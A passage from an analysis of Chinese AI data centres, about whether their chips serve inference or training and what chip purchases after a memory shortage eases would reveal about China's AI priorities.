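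Knowing what the chips are used for would also help reveal China's intentions. El Español reports that, according to officials, over 80 per cent of Horinger's computing capacity serves Beijing over fast connections. Fast connections matter more for answering users than for training, so this is consistent with an effort to put AI into wide use. VNET, which operates another campus in Ulanqab, says the site handles requests related to training. Epoch AI thinks ByteDance may be the user there but labels this speculative. Records of the jobs run at both sites would be far better evidence than descriptions from officials or the company.

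The best test may come when the shortage eases. If Chinese memory production grows as Epoch AI expects, Huawei should be able to make many more chips by 2028. If the shortage has been holding Chinese developers back, they should then buy chips as fast as Huawei can make them and start much larger training runs. If China is not racing, spending on training should stay modest even with chips available. If its priority is wide use, most of the new chips should go to serving customers.
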